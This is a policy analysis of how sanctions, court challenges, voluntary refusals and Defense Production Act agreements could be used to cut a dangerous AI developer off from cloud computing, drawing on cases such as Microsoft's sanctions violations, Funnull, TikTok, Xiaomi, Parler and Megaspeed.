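OFAC found that more than 100 blocked persons benefited from Microsoft's software and services. Most of the violations involved Russian customers or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold much of its software through other companies, which sometimes didn't say who the final customer was. Its screening also missed names in Cyrillic and Chinese, even though many customers had supplied their details in those scripts. Microsoft also sometimes failed to recheck existing customers promptly after OFAC changed its list. This is the most worrying failure for a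 cutoff, because the target will usually be an existing customer.

Some employees deliberately got around the checks. After OFAC listed the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft rejected one of its subsidiaries as a customer. Employees at Microsoft Russia then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a false name.

Amazon's violations mostly involved cheap retail goods. Its software missed correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List several hundred times, according to OFAC (2020). It also failed to flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", because it recognised neither the city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea.

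SAP's case concerned users in Iran, so the main problem was location. OFAC (2021) found that an internal audit in 2006 had recommended checking where customers were downloading software, but SAP didn't introduce such screening until 2015. Only eight of the 190 violations were sales of cloud subscriptions. American cloud businesses that SAP had acquired made those sales, and some of these businesses had no sanctions controls when SAP bought them. The number of sales understates how many people had access. European Sanctions' *German software company to pay $8m over unlawful Iran exports* (2021) describes a wider case involving more than 20,000 software releases and about 2,360 cloud users in Iran.

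Such failures still happen. In March 2026, the law firm Willkie (2026) described a $1.1 million settlement over 481 apparent violations at the broker TradeStation between June 2021 and June 2022, after several of the broker's controls failed.

These cases don't establish a general error rate. Microsoft, Amazon and SAP reported their own violations, so the figures exclude any they didn't find, and OFAC didn't publish how many prohibited customers their screening had stopped. The companies have also improved their screening. Microsoft, for example, now screens customers continuously and has investigators who together know 16 foreign languages.

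The transactions averaged about $9,000 at Microsoft and $19,000 at SAP, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. One month's rent for 20,000 H100s would be more than twice the value of all Microsoft's violations over nearly seven years. A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer renting that many chips, but its sales staff would have a strong reason to protect the account, as the Stroygazmontazh orders suggest.

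### How quickly companies cut off Funnull

The sanctions on Funnull Technology are the closest precedent for a cloud cutoff. Funnull, based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment sites. American victims reported losing more than $200 million, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*. On 29 May 2025 OFAC listed Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, under the cyber programme. The FBI published technical details of Funnull's network the same day to help companies find it.

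Amazon and Microsoft had months of warning before the sanctions. The security firm Silent Push reported in October 2024 that Funnull was using their clouds, and in January 2025 it found many of the same addresses still in use. Both companies then promised to remove Funnull. By the day of the sanctions, Silent Push no longer saw Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network, but it still saw Amazon addresses, including one server that seemed to date from 2023 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts related to the group that year.

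Other companies were slower to act against Liu's personal accounts. YouTube seems to have removed Liu's channel in mid-June. Five weeks after the sanctions, Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* listed 15 services that still hosted accounts Silent Push attributed to Liu, including PayPal, Vercel (a cloud host) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models). Silent Push couldn't confirm that every account was Liu's, partly because the name is common.

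Some companies acted faster when a journalist asked questions. LinkedIn deleted Liu's account on 3 July, within hours of an inquiry from KrebsOnSecurity (2025), and Meta removed Liu's account, pages and groups the same day. GitHub said it locks the accounts of sanctioned users but leaves their public code available. PayPal replied on 7 July with a general statement about fighting financial crime.

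Some of these companies may have had no duty to remove everything. Meta said sanctions do not always bar a person from having a presence on its platform. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that banks have well-established systems for cutting off sanctioned customers, while technology companies may do less, especially with free accounts.

The sanctions did not stop the criminal network behind Funnull. In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions* reported that the network had grown and was still using compromised accounts to host services on big American clouds.

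An AI developer couldn't run a large training job on such scattered accounts. Journalists and competitors would also watch its main provider from the first day. But the Funnull case is a fair guide to how long a developer might keep its smaller accounts, one of which could hold a copy of the model.

### Suspending training, stored models and public services

A provider can lock an account in seconds, but it should block outgoing data first. If it only disables the developer's passwords, a program that is already running may keep sending files abroad. Once the provider has blocked outgoing data and disabled access, it can save the work and stop the machines.

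**Running jobs.** Developers save the state of a large training run at regular intervals so that a machine failure doesn't ruin it. If the provider stops the run without warning, the developer loses only the work since the last save, provided it eventually gets its files back. A final save would usually take minutes and would preserve that work in case the government later lifts the order. A government that considers the unfinished model dangerous may prefer to stop the run immediately.

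The provider can delete the developer's stored model weights, return them or hold them where the developer can't reach them. Deletion can't be reversed if the order turns out to be a mistake, and returning the weights would let the developer continue elsewhere. Holding them seems best, and a sanctions listing probably requires it. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, 14 terabytes would cost about $280 a month to store. The order should still specify who pays and how the provider must protect the files from theft. Carpathia faced the problem of who pays in the Megaupload case.

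If the second cloud immediately shuts down a chatbot the developer already offers to the public, people who had no part in the training lose a service they may depend on. Businesses that built products on the model may have only a day to find a replacement. Anthropic's customers experienced something similar when the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order should specify whether other companies may keep running copies of the developer's models. If the developer has published the weights, some of those copies will be on accounts the developer doesn't control.

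### Immediate suspension or a wind-down

Immediate suspension prevents the developer from finishing its run or moving its files. A wind-down period gives the chatbot's users time to find another service, but it also gives the developer time to prepare. OFAC has sometimes allowed wind-down periods of several weeks. When President Obama banned most American business with Crimea on 19 December 2014, OFAC gave companies until 1 February 2015 to wind down their operations there.

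The government could set a later cutoff for public services than for training. On 1 March the first cloud would stop the training run, and the developer would immediately lose its 20,000-chip cluster. The second cloud would keep the chatbot online for another two weeks to give users time to leave, but would limit it to its current 3,000 chips, block large outgoing transfers and refuse to load new models.

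The second cloud would have to make sure that the 3,000 chips were serving the public. That could be difficult, because reinforcement learning, a common training method, has a model produce many answers and then trains it on the best ones, so much of the work looks like ordinary use. The 3,000-chip limit would still prevent a very large training run. If the danger comes from the developer's training, this arrangement seems better than giving all its accounts the same deadline. It would be less suitable if the public model were helping people carry out attacks.

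### Preserving data and reporting back

Providers should keep the records that investigators or a court may need, including contracts, payments, login records and a history of chip use. Customers cut off by mistake would also need these records to challenge the decision. Providers could also copy everything in the developer's storage, which would preserve more evidence but might include the private conversations of thousands of chatbot users. Locking the original storage and copying only account records at first would avoid spreading those conversations further.

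OFAC usually gives companies ten business days to report blocked property, which is too long when a training run might finish in a month. Companies can also miss deadlines. Amazon reported 245 Crimea transactions on time under the 2015 wind-down licence but another 362 late, and OFAC treated those 362 as unauthorised.

A cutoff order could require each provider to send a short report within 24 hours, listing the accounts it found, the number of chips it stopped and any doubtful matches. Providers that found nothing should report that too. Sanctions rules don't normally require this, so officials can't tell whether a provider that reports nothing has searched its accounts.

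Officials could compare the reports with their own estimate of the developer's computing power. If they expected 28,000 H100s and the two known hosts reported 23,000, they would have reason to ask resellers about the other 5,000. The gap might also come from an error in the estimate, since outsiders rarely know exactly how many chips a developer uses. Providers would need to repeat the search whenever officials identified another affiliate.

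## Defending, correcting and lifting an order

A cutoff helps only while it stays in force. A developer that loses access to 20,000 chips will probably sue within days and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the cutoff while the lawsuit continues. It can also ask the agency for a licence or for removal from the list, but that usually takes longer.

### How courts review national-security orders

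To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it will probably win its case and that it will suffer harm that a later victory would not repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the public interest. The harm is easier to prove because a company usually can't recover damages from the federal government, so most of the argument is about who will win.

Most challenges rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which courts can cancel an agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. The judge asks whether the evidence the agency had at the time could reasonably support its decision and whether the agency explained its reasoning. The judge does not decide whether the developer is dangerous. In national-security cases, judges are especially reluctant to question an agency's view of the facts. They defer less on what a statute means, particularly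 since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

The Act does not apply to the President. If the President named the developer in an executive order, the developer would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the developer. Two appeals courts have ruled on what the government must give a company that has constitutional rights. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that an American company with Chinese owners was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the President made it sell its wind farms. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC should have considered giving an Oregon charity a summary of the classified evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance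 see the evidence. The charity still lost because the court thought these steps would not have changed the result.

### What foreign and American developers can argue

A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally has no constitutional rights there, though it can still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that rents American chips has a better claim to such rights, because it usually has prepaid money and files in the country. It may then be entitled to learn the reasons for the order and respond to them.

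Courts have often let OFAC block a target's property before giving its reasons, because a warning would let the target move its money. A developer that was warned could copy its model abroad just as easily, so the argument seems at least as strong for cutting off computing.

A recent case gives foreign companies more protection. In January 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on its list of Chinese military companies without warning (Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*). In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that such companies are entitled to due process before their listings become final, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), published by Akin, the law firm that represented Hesai. However, the list mainly excludes companies from certain government contracts, grants and loans, as the D.C. Circuit (2026)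 explained in a related case. Warning a company about such a listing does little harm, so OFAC could reasonably argue that a blocking order is different.

A wholly American developer has stronger rights. In the Oregon charity's case, the Ninth Circuit also held that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze its assets. The Texas company could add a free-speech claim by arguing that training a model is expression. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but none is known to have decided whether a training run counts. The government would reply that it is limiting the use of machines, regardless of the model's content. Anthropic's free-speech victory in California doesn't settle whether training is speech, because that case concerned punishment for criticising officials.

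### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. On 18 September the Commerce Department published lists of banned services, which included internet hosting for both apps. Courts suspended both hosting bans before they took effect.

WeChat's American users brought the first successful case, *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the ban on 19 September, the day before it was due to start. She found serious free-speech questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The government had considerable evidence about Chinese technology in general but only "modest" evidence about WeChat, and it had milder options, such as keeping the app off government devices.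 Beeler did not accept the users' separate argument that the ban violated IEEPA's exemption for personal communications.

TikTok won on the IEEPA exemptions. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. On 30 October, in a case brought by users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania suspended all the TikTok bans, and Nichols did the same on 7 December.

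The two judges read the word "indirectly" in IEEPA differently. As ASIL Insights (2021) explains, Beetlestone looked at the effect of the ban, which would have stopped Americans from exchanging information on the app. In his December ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nichols looked at the government's stated goals. He suggested that closing a newspaper for smuggling drugs might be lawful under IEEPA, but cutting off its internet hosting to stop its news would not be. The government's documents listed stopping Chinese propaganda as one reason for the TikTok ban. Nichols also faulted Commerce for not considering whether a sale of TikTok would remove the danger.

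These rulings suggest that officials should justify a cutoff order as a limit on training, not as a response to what a chatbot tells its users. The IEEPA exemptions remain a bigger obstacle to shutting down a public chatbot than to stopping training, especially under Beetlestone's test. The chatbot's American users could also bring a free-speech claim that the foreign developer might not have, although they would usually have other chatbots available. Officials should also record why limiting the number of chips or requiring an inspection would not be enough.

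A law passed by Congress would be easier to defend. In 2024 Congress prohibited American companies from hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge.

### Xiaomi's challenge to its Pentagon listing

Even a deferential judge will reject a listing with very little evidence behind it. On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from holding its shares. Xiaomi sued on 29 January, and Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing on 12 March, three days before the restrictions were due to start (*Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, 2021).

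The Pentagon gave two pages of reasons for listing Xiaomi and misquoted the statute. It relied on Xiaomi's investment in AI and 5G, and on a Chinese government award to its chief executive. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a popular chilli sauce. The statute covered only companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or government, and Contreras found that Xiaomi was none of these. He also worried that the Pentagon's reasoning could apply to any Chinese company working on technology with military uses. The government dropped the listing that May.

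Nearly every AI developer would fit the Pentagon's description of Xiaomi. The government needs evidence of military links to cut off a developer on those grounds. An executive order based on the size of a training run would not require that evidence.

In a similar case, a judge in the same court suspended the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec on 7 August 2026 after finding factual problems with all of the Pentagon's three reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

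### Tornado Cash and the meaning of property

In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, software that hides the source of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' deposits. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Willett (2024) explained that IEEPA allows the government to block only property, which has to be something a person can own. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up control of its central programs, so nobody could change or remove them, or stop anyone from using them. The court did not defer to OFAC's broader definition of property. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

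The Tornado Cash ruling does little to protect a customer renting computing power. A cloud provider owns its machines, has a contract with the customer and can switch the machines off. The customer can also own its account and prepaid balance. The court described a service as involving human effort, and although a cloud runs largely automatically, people still operate it. The court also distinguished Tornado Cash from software that someone controls.

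The case matters more for models whose weights are already public. OFAC could still block the developer's accounts, but it would struggle to treat every copy on other people's computers as the developer's property. If a listed developer rented chips through a marketplace run by software that nobody controls, OFAC might be unable to block the software, but it could still forbid Americans to rent their machines to the developer.

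### Whether a court would act in time

| Measure | Government acted | Court ruled against it | Restrictions in force meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat ban | 18 September 2020 | 19 September 2020 | No |
| TikTok hosting ban | 18 September 2020 | 30 October 2020 | No |
| Xiaomi listing | 14 January 2021 | 12 March 2021 | Share ban not yet |
| Tornado Cash listing | 8 August 2022 | 26 November 2024 | Yes |
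| Hesai listing | January 2024 | August 2026 | Yes |

In the three quick cases, the government had announced a future start date, and the judges acted before that date. The other two cases lasted more than two years while the restrictions were in force. If a cutoff started immediately, the developer would have no upcoming start date to cite when asking for a quick ruling, though a judge could still issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two.

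If a court took six weeks to rule on the order, a developer cut off from 20,000 chips would lose about 20 million chip-hours. Even if the developer won, it might not get the chips back, because an injunction against the government doesn't oblige the cloud to serve it again, and the cloud may already have rented the cluster to someone else. But if a judge suspended the order in the first week and the cloud resumed service, the developer could finish a month-long training run before an appeals court restored it. The government therefore needs its evidence ready for the first hearing.

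### Licences, delisting and conditions

A customer needs the fastest remedy when it is cut off by mistake because its name resembles the target's. OFAC's 2024 rule in the Federal Register describes a procedure for releasing property blocked through mistaken identity or a typing error. A provider can help by rechecking the match before reporting the property as blocked.

The developer itself can apply for a specific licence or petition for removal from the list. OFAC's rules set no deadline for deciding either request. Under its guidance on petitions, OFAC tries to send its first questionnaire, if it needs one, within 90 days, which is already long enough to ruin many training schedules. For export licences, a 1995 executive order gives agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President.

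The government has sometimes lifted restrictions in exchange for outside supervision. Commerce cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American exports on 15 April 2018, and the company soon stopped its main operations. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to host a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. OFAC listed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018 because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska, and removed it in January 2019, after Deripaska reduced his stake and the company accepted independent directors and continuing audits.

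OFAC could similarly license an AI developer to rent up to 3,000 chips from one named provider, which would report the developer's use of them every month. The provider could check that limit itself, but checking the developer's promises about training data or safety tests would require outside inspectors. They would also have to check the developer's machines abroad, because otherwise it could follow the agreed plan in the United States and its original plan elsewhere.

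An expiry date would end the restrictions without anyone having to apply. National emergencies under IEEPA lapse after a year unless the President renews them, but Presidents routinely do. A cutoff aimed at one training run could end much sooner. But a developer that still had its saved work could resume the run the day the order expired, so officials would need to decide before then whether the danger remained.

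### Preventing misuse without losing speed

The power to cut off a company's cloud computing within hours could also be used against political opponents or commercial rivals. The WeChat users alleged that Trump issued his order partly to help his re-election, though Beeler ruled for them without deciding whether that was true. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, and officials of the International Criminal Court have lost some American services because of US sanctions. Commercial misuse is also plausible, because Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. A provider in that position could report a rival's training run as dangerous and benefit from the cutoff.

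**Published criteria** would make it harder for officials to invent a reason to punish a particular company. If the order applied to every training run above a certain size that lacked specified safeguards, a disfavoured developer could point to others doing the same thing. Writing the criteria might take months, but it would not slow individual orders if the government did it in advance. The main drawback is that developers could plan runs just below the size limit. Officials could also choose which violations to pursue.

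Requiring a judge's approval before the cutoff would protect better against retaliation. As with a search warrant, approval need not take long if officials have already prepared their evidence. For emergencies, Congress could copy the law on foreign intelligence surveillance, which lets the Attorney General start surveillance immediately but requires an application to a court within seven days. An emergency cutoff would then face no added delay, though an innocent developer could lose a week of training.

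Short expiry dates also don't slow the first response. A 14-day order that only a judge could extend would prevent officials from leaving an order in place for years on a weak case. But officials would have to gather much of their evidence in those two weeks, and a developer might delay its answers in the hope that the order would lapse. To discourage such delay, the law could pause the deadline while the developer withheld records that the judge had ordered it to produce.

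## Government order and single-firm refusal compared

A cloud provider can drop a dangerous customer without waiting for the government, often within hours, and it can refuse customers whom no sanctions programme covers. But the refusal applies only to its own machines, so the customer can look for a replacement. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each cut off a prominent customer since 2021, and none of them seems to have lacked a replacement for more than a few months.

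| | Government order | Refusal by one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if a legal power already fits, but agencies may argue for months first | Hours, if the contract allows it |
| Coverage | Every provider in the jurisdiction | One provider |
| Information | Intelligence, and records from several providers | The provider's own records, and public reports |
| Durability | Until the government, a court or an expiry date ends it | Until the provider changes its mind |
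| Cost to the provider | Lost revenue, but domestic rivals can't take the customer | Lost revenue, which a rival may gain |
| Legal risk | Mostly the government's, if the provider complies | A lawsuit from the customer |

The provider's legal risk depends mainly on its contract. When Amazon dropped the social network Parler in 2021, its contract banned activities that "may be harmful to others" and let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules. Parler argued that it was entitled to 30 days to correct a breach, but the judge found that another clause allowed Amazon to act at once. A provider could apply a similar ban on harmful activities to dangerous AI training, though the developer would certainly dispute it. A large developer also has the bargaining power to demand time to correct a breach, and 30 days can be long enough to finish a large training run.

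A provider that cuts off a customer under a government order faces less legal risk than one that does so on its own. IEEPA protects a provider from liability for what it does in good faith to comply with an order, and the Defense Production Act has a similar protection.

### Why one refusal is rarely enough

A provider that refuses a developer renting 20,000 H100s might lose about $29 million a month until it finds another customer. If the developer moves to a competitor, the competitor gets the money and the training continues, so an executive who expects this may decide that refusing isn't worth the lost revenue. A government order removes this reason to keep serving the developer, because domestic competitors can't serve it either.

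Voluntary refusal works best, and costs the provider least, when chips are scarce. The provider can probably rent the same cluster to someone else within weeks, and its former customer will have trouble finding another cluster. When chips are plentiful, refusing is expensive and competitors are eager for the customer's business.

A single firm's refusal is no use against a developer that belongs to its own provider, as Google DeepMind belongs to Google. Heim and colleagues wanted their proposed rules for compute providers to cover a company's internal use too, so that an AI company couldn't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

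### A simple model of refusal

Suppose *n* providers could each supply the cluster a developer needs, and each refuses independently with probability *q*. The developer is shut out only if all of them refuse, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ. With six providers and an 80% chance of refusal at each, that probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the developer finds a willing provider about three times in four.

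If the government orders all six domestic providers to refuse and each obeys 98% of the time, the developer is shut out 89% of the time. A 50% chance that a foreign provider serves the developer instead halves both figures, to 13% and 44%.

These inputs are made up for illustration. Past sanctions settlements don't provide a general compliance rate, and the 98% assumes that providers know who the customer is. The table shows how the results change under other made-up assumptions.

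| Assumptions | Developer shut out by voluntary refusals | Developer shut out by an order |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent providers | 26% | 89% |
| The same, with an even chance that a foreign provider steps in | 13% | 44% |
| Providers react to the same public evidence | 47% | 89% |
| Each provider has only a 30% chance of having a free cluster | 69% | 96% |
| Scarce clusters, and a foreign provider that is willing half the time | 59% | 82% |

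The third row drops the assumption that providers decide independently. In half of all cases, the public evidence against the developer is so strong that each provider refuses with 98% probability. In the other half, it is weak, and each refuses with 62% probability. The average probability of refusal is still 80%, but refusals now tend to occur together, so it is more likely that all six providers refuse.

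Refusals by some providers can also make another less likely to refuse. Once five have refused, the sixth can charge a desperate customer more. If this reduces the sixth provider's chance of refusing to 50%, the developer is shut out only 16% of the time. A complete shutout is even less likely if the first provider refuses because of something that only it has seen. If each of the other five then has a 20% chance of refusing, all five will refuse about once in 3,000 cases.

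In the fourth row, a provider helps the developer only if it is willing and has a suitable cluster free that month. Scarcity therefore has much of the same effect as an order, but only temporarily, because contracts end and new data centres open. A developer that can wait will have a better chance each month.

The number of providers matters just as much. A developer that needs only 200 chips might have 60 possible suppliers instead of six. The chance that all 60 refuse voluntarily is less than one in 600,000. Even if each provider obeyed a government order 98% of the time, the order would shut the developer out only 30% of the time.

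### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, removed few posts. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, told Parler it would suspend the site's hosting the following night. AWS said Parler had no effective way to deal with posts inciting violence, and Parler later acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The site went offline overnight on 10–11 January, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

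Parler sued that morning, but on 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to make Amazon restore service. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that by then Parler had only a basic web page, run through a Russian-owned service. The social network returned on 15 February, after five weeks offline, with hosting from SkySilk, a small Californian company.

Amazon's refusal to host Parler may have discouraged other hosts. According to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, Parler argued in court that the refusal had made it "toxic" by leading other hosts to believe that Parler couldn't control its content. If Parler was right, one large provider's refusal led several others to refuse. Parler had an interest in making this argument, but it would help explain why a site that needed only ordinary web servers took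 five weeks to return.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It kept providing other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

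Unit 8200 had seven weeks' warning before the cutoff. It seems to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS, according to *The Guardian*'s account in *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data before the cutoff and that its operations were unharmed. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but the early move makes their statement believable.

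As of July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. An AI developer would have far less to move, so even a day's warning would probably be enough to save its work.

Microsoft also depended on outsiders to learn what its customer was doing. Its policy was not to look at customers' content in such an investigation, so it examined its own financial records, documents and messages. Smith, the company's president, thanked *The Guardian* in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* for reporting that drew on sources with information Microsoft could not access.

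### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out AI chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including to Chinese customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was breaking export controls, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported by ABC News, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

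Nvidia's chips continued to reach Megaspeed. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A GB300 is rated at more than twice the 8-bit speed of an H100, so these imports were equivalent to at least 35,000 H100s. One plausible source is the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told US officials these companies sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had.

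How much Nvidia gave up is uncertain. Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote in October 2025 that Megaspeed itself had stopped ordering, after Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling. Nvidia also acted only a month after Commerce had asked for its records, so it may have expected a government restriction. But in November 2025 Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not.

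A second company, Bridge Data Centres, then removed Megaspeed from its buildings in Malaysia in February 2026 without being ordered to. Tom's Hardware described the decision in *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but Commerce "has the pen" (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back to protect relations with China. A government that can act within days may still wait more than a year for reasons unrelated to the danger.

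The listing also caused an argument because it left out a footnote that similar listings often use to cover foreign-made products containing American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block chip sales to Megaspeed at all. BIS replied that its existing rules covered advanced chips made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

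Even so, the listing quickly affected DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company that rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. The listing restricts sales of goods and technology to Megaspeed but doesn't clearly require a foreign company to stop renting capacity to it. DayOne nevertheless began contacting its lenders the next day and said it would end the contracts within 90 days, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The listing was probably not its only reason, because DayOne also wanted to sell shares in the United States and Commerce had tightened its rules on data centres in Malaysia a week earlier.

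At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that xAI's Colossus used, 18 megawatts would power about 12,000 chips. If Megaspeed's unit could keep using them for the full 90 days, it would have time to continue or move several months' worth of planned training.

### How closely these cases resemble AI training

Parler needed ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. A developer that needs 20,000 linked AI chips has far fewer choices. It must also get its training software working reliably on the new cluster, which takes longer if the chips are a different type. Five weeks therefore seems optimistic for a large developer that starts looking only after it loses its provider. But a well-funded developer that expects trouble can reserve a second cluster, and it may be less notorious than Parler was that January.

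The Unit 8200 case is a good guide to how easily a customer can move its files elsewhere, but not to how easily it can replace its chips, because storage is a standard service with many sellers.

Nvidia's decision also differs from a cloud refusal because refusing to sell chips doesn't affect the ones a customer already has. Megaspeed could keep running its machines, and Commerce allowed Nvidia to send it replacement parts. A cloud provider that closes an account stops the work at once, so Megaspeed's experience understates the immediate effect of a cloud refusal. It is more useful as a warning about intermediaries, since a reseller can pass on rented capacity just as a server maker can pass on chips.

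### Why providers can't simply agree to refuse

Six providers that all distrusted a developer could shut it out by agreeing to refuse it service, but that agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a group boycott, where competitors agree to refuse a customer. The customer can sue for three times its losses, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

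Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous to allow.

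Since the 1980s, the Supreme Court has treated joint refusals as automatically illegal mainly when powerful firms use them to harm competitors. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of other joint refusals. Cloud providers would struggle to benefit from this distinction because Google develops models that compete with those of its cloud customers, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in AI developers. A developer that all three refused to serve could plausibly claim that they had agreed to do so to protect their own models or investments.

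Each provider may refuse a customer on its own, even if it knows others have done so. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to suppress a competitor, but it had no evidence of any agreement. An Amazon executive swore that the company's policy was never to discuss one customer with another. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington found Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight" and noted that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough.

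A provider can therefore publish its reasons for refusing a developer and let its competitors draw their own conclusions. This would make the providers' decisions more correlated, as in the third row of the table, without an agreement between them. But the developer might sue for defamation if the accusation were false, and Parler seemed to be moving toward such a claim in its later arguments. Providers could also develop common methods for assessing dangerous training, while each decides for itself whom to serve. That would be safer than discussing a particular customer, though they would still need legal advice.

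### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides an option between separate refusals and an order. It lets the government bring competing companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" that helps provide for the national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust lawsuits and prosecutions.

The President or the President's delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it. A federal official then chairs meetings with the companies, normally after public notice. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring agency must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

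Section 708 agreements take time to set up. In 2020 FEMA used one to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It held a public meeting on 21 May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. A month-long training run could start and finish in that time, so the government would have to negotiate an agreement with cloud providers before it had a particular developer in mind. The agreement could set out what evidence would justify a refusal, how officials would share it, and how quickly providers would act.

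To use the antitrust defence, a company must show that the agreement covered its action and that it followed the rules. It loses the defence if the customer proves that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. A separate defence applies to breach of contract claims, but only for actions taken during an emergency.

A voluntary agreement to cut off an AI developer would also be an unusual use of section 708. Past agreements have mostly helped companies increase or share supplies, such as medical equipment, oil tankers and cargo ships. As under the Act's allocation powers, the government would have to argue that preventing a dangerous training run helps provide for the national defence. Its case would be somewhat easier here because the providers would take part voluntarily. Section 708 is also permanent, whereas the allocation powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

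The main weakness of an agreement among providers is that some can decline to join. If all six providers in the earlier model joined and each refused the developer 95% of the time, the developer would be shut out in 74% of cases, compared with 26% if they refused separately. But if one provider stayed out because it wanted the business, and refused only 20% of the time, the figure would fall to 15%. An agreement therefore needs nearly every capable provider to join, including the neoclouds that might gain most from staying out.

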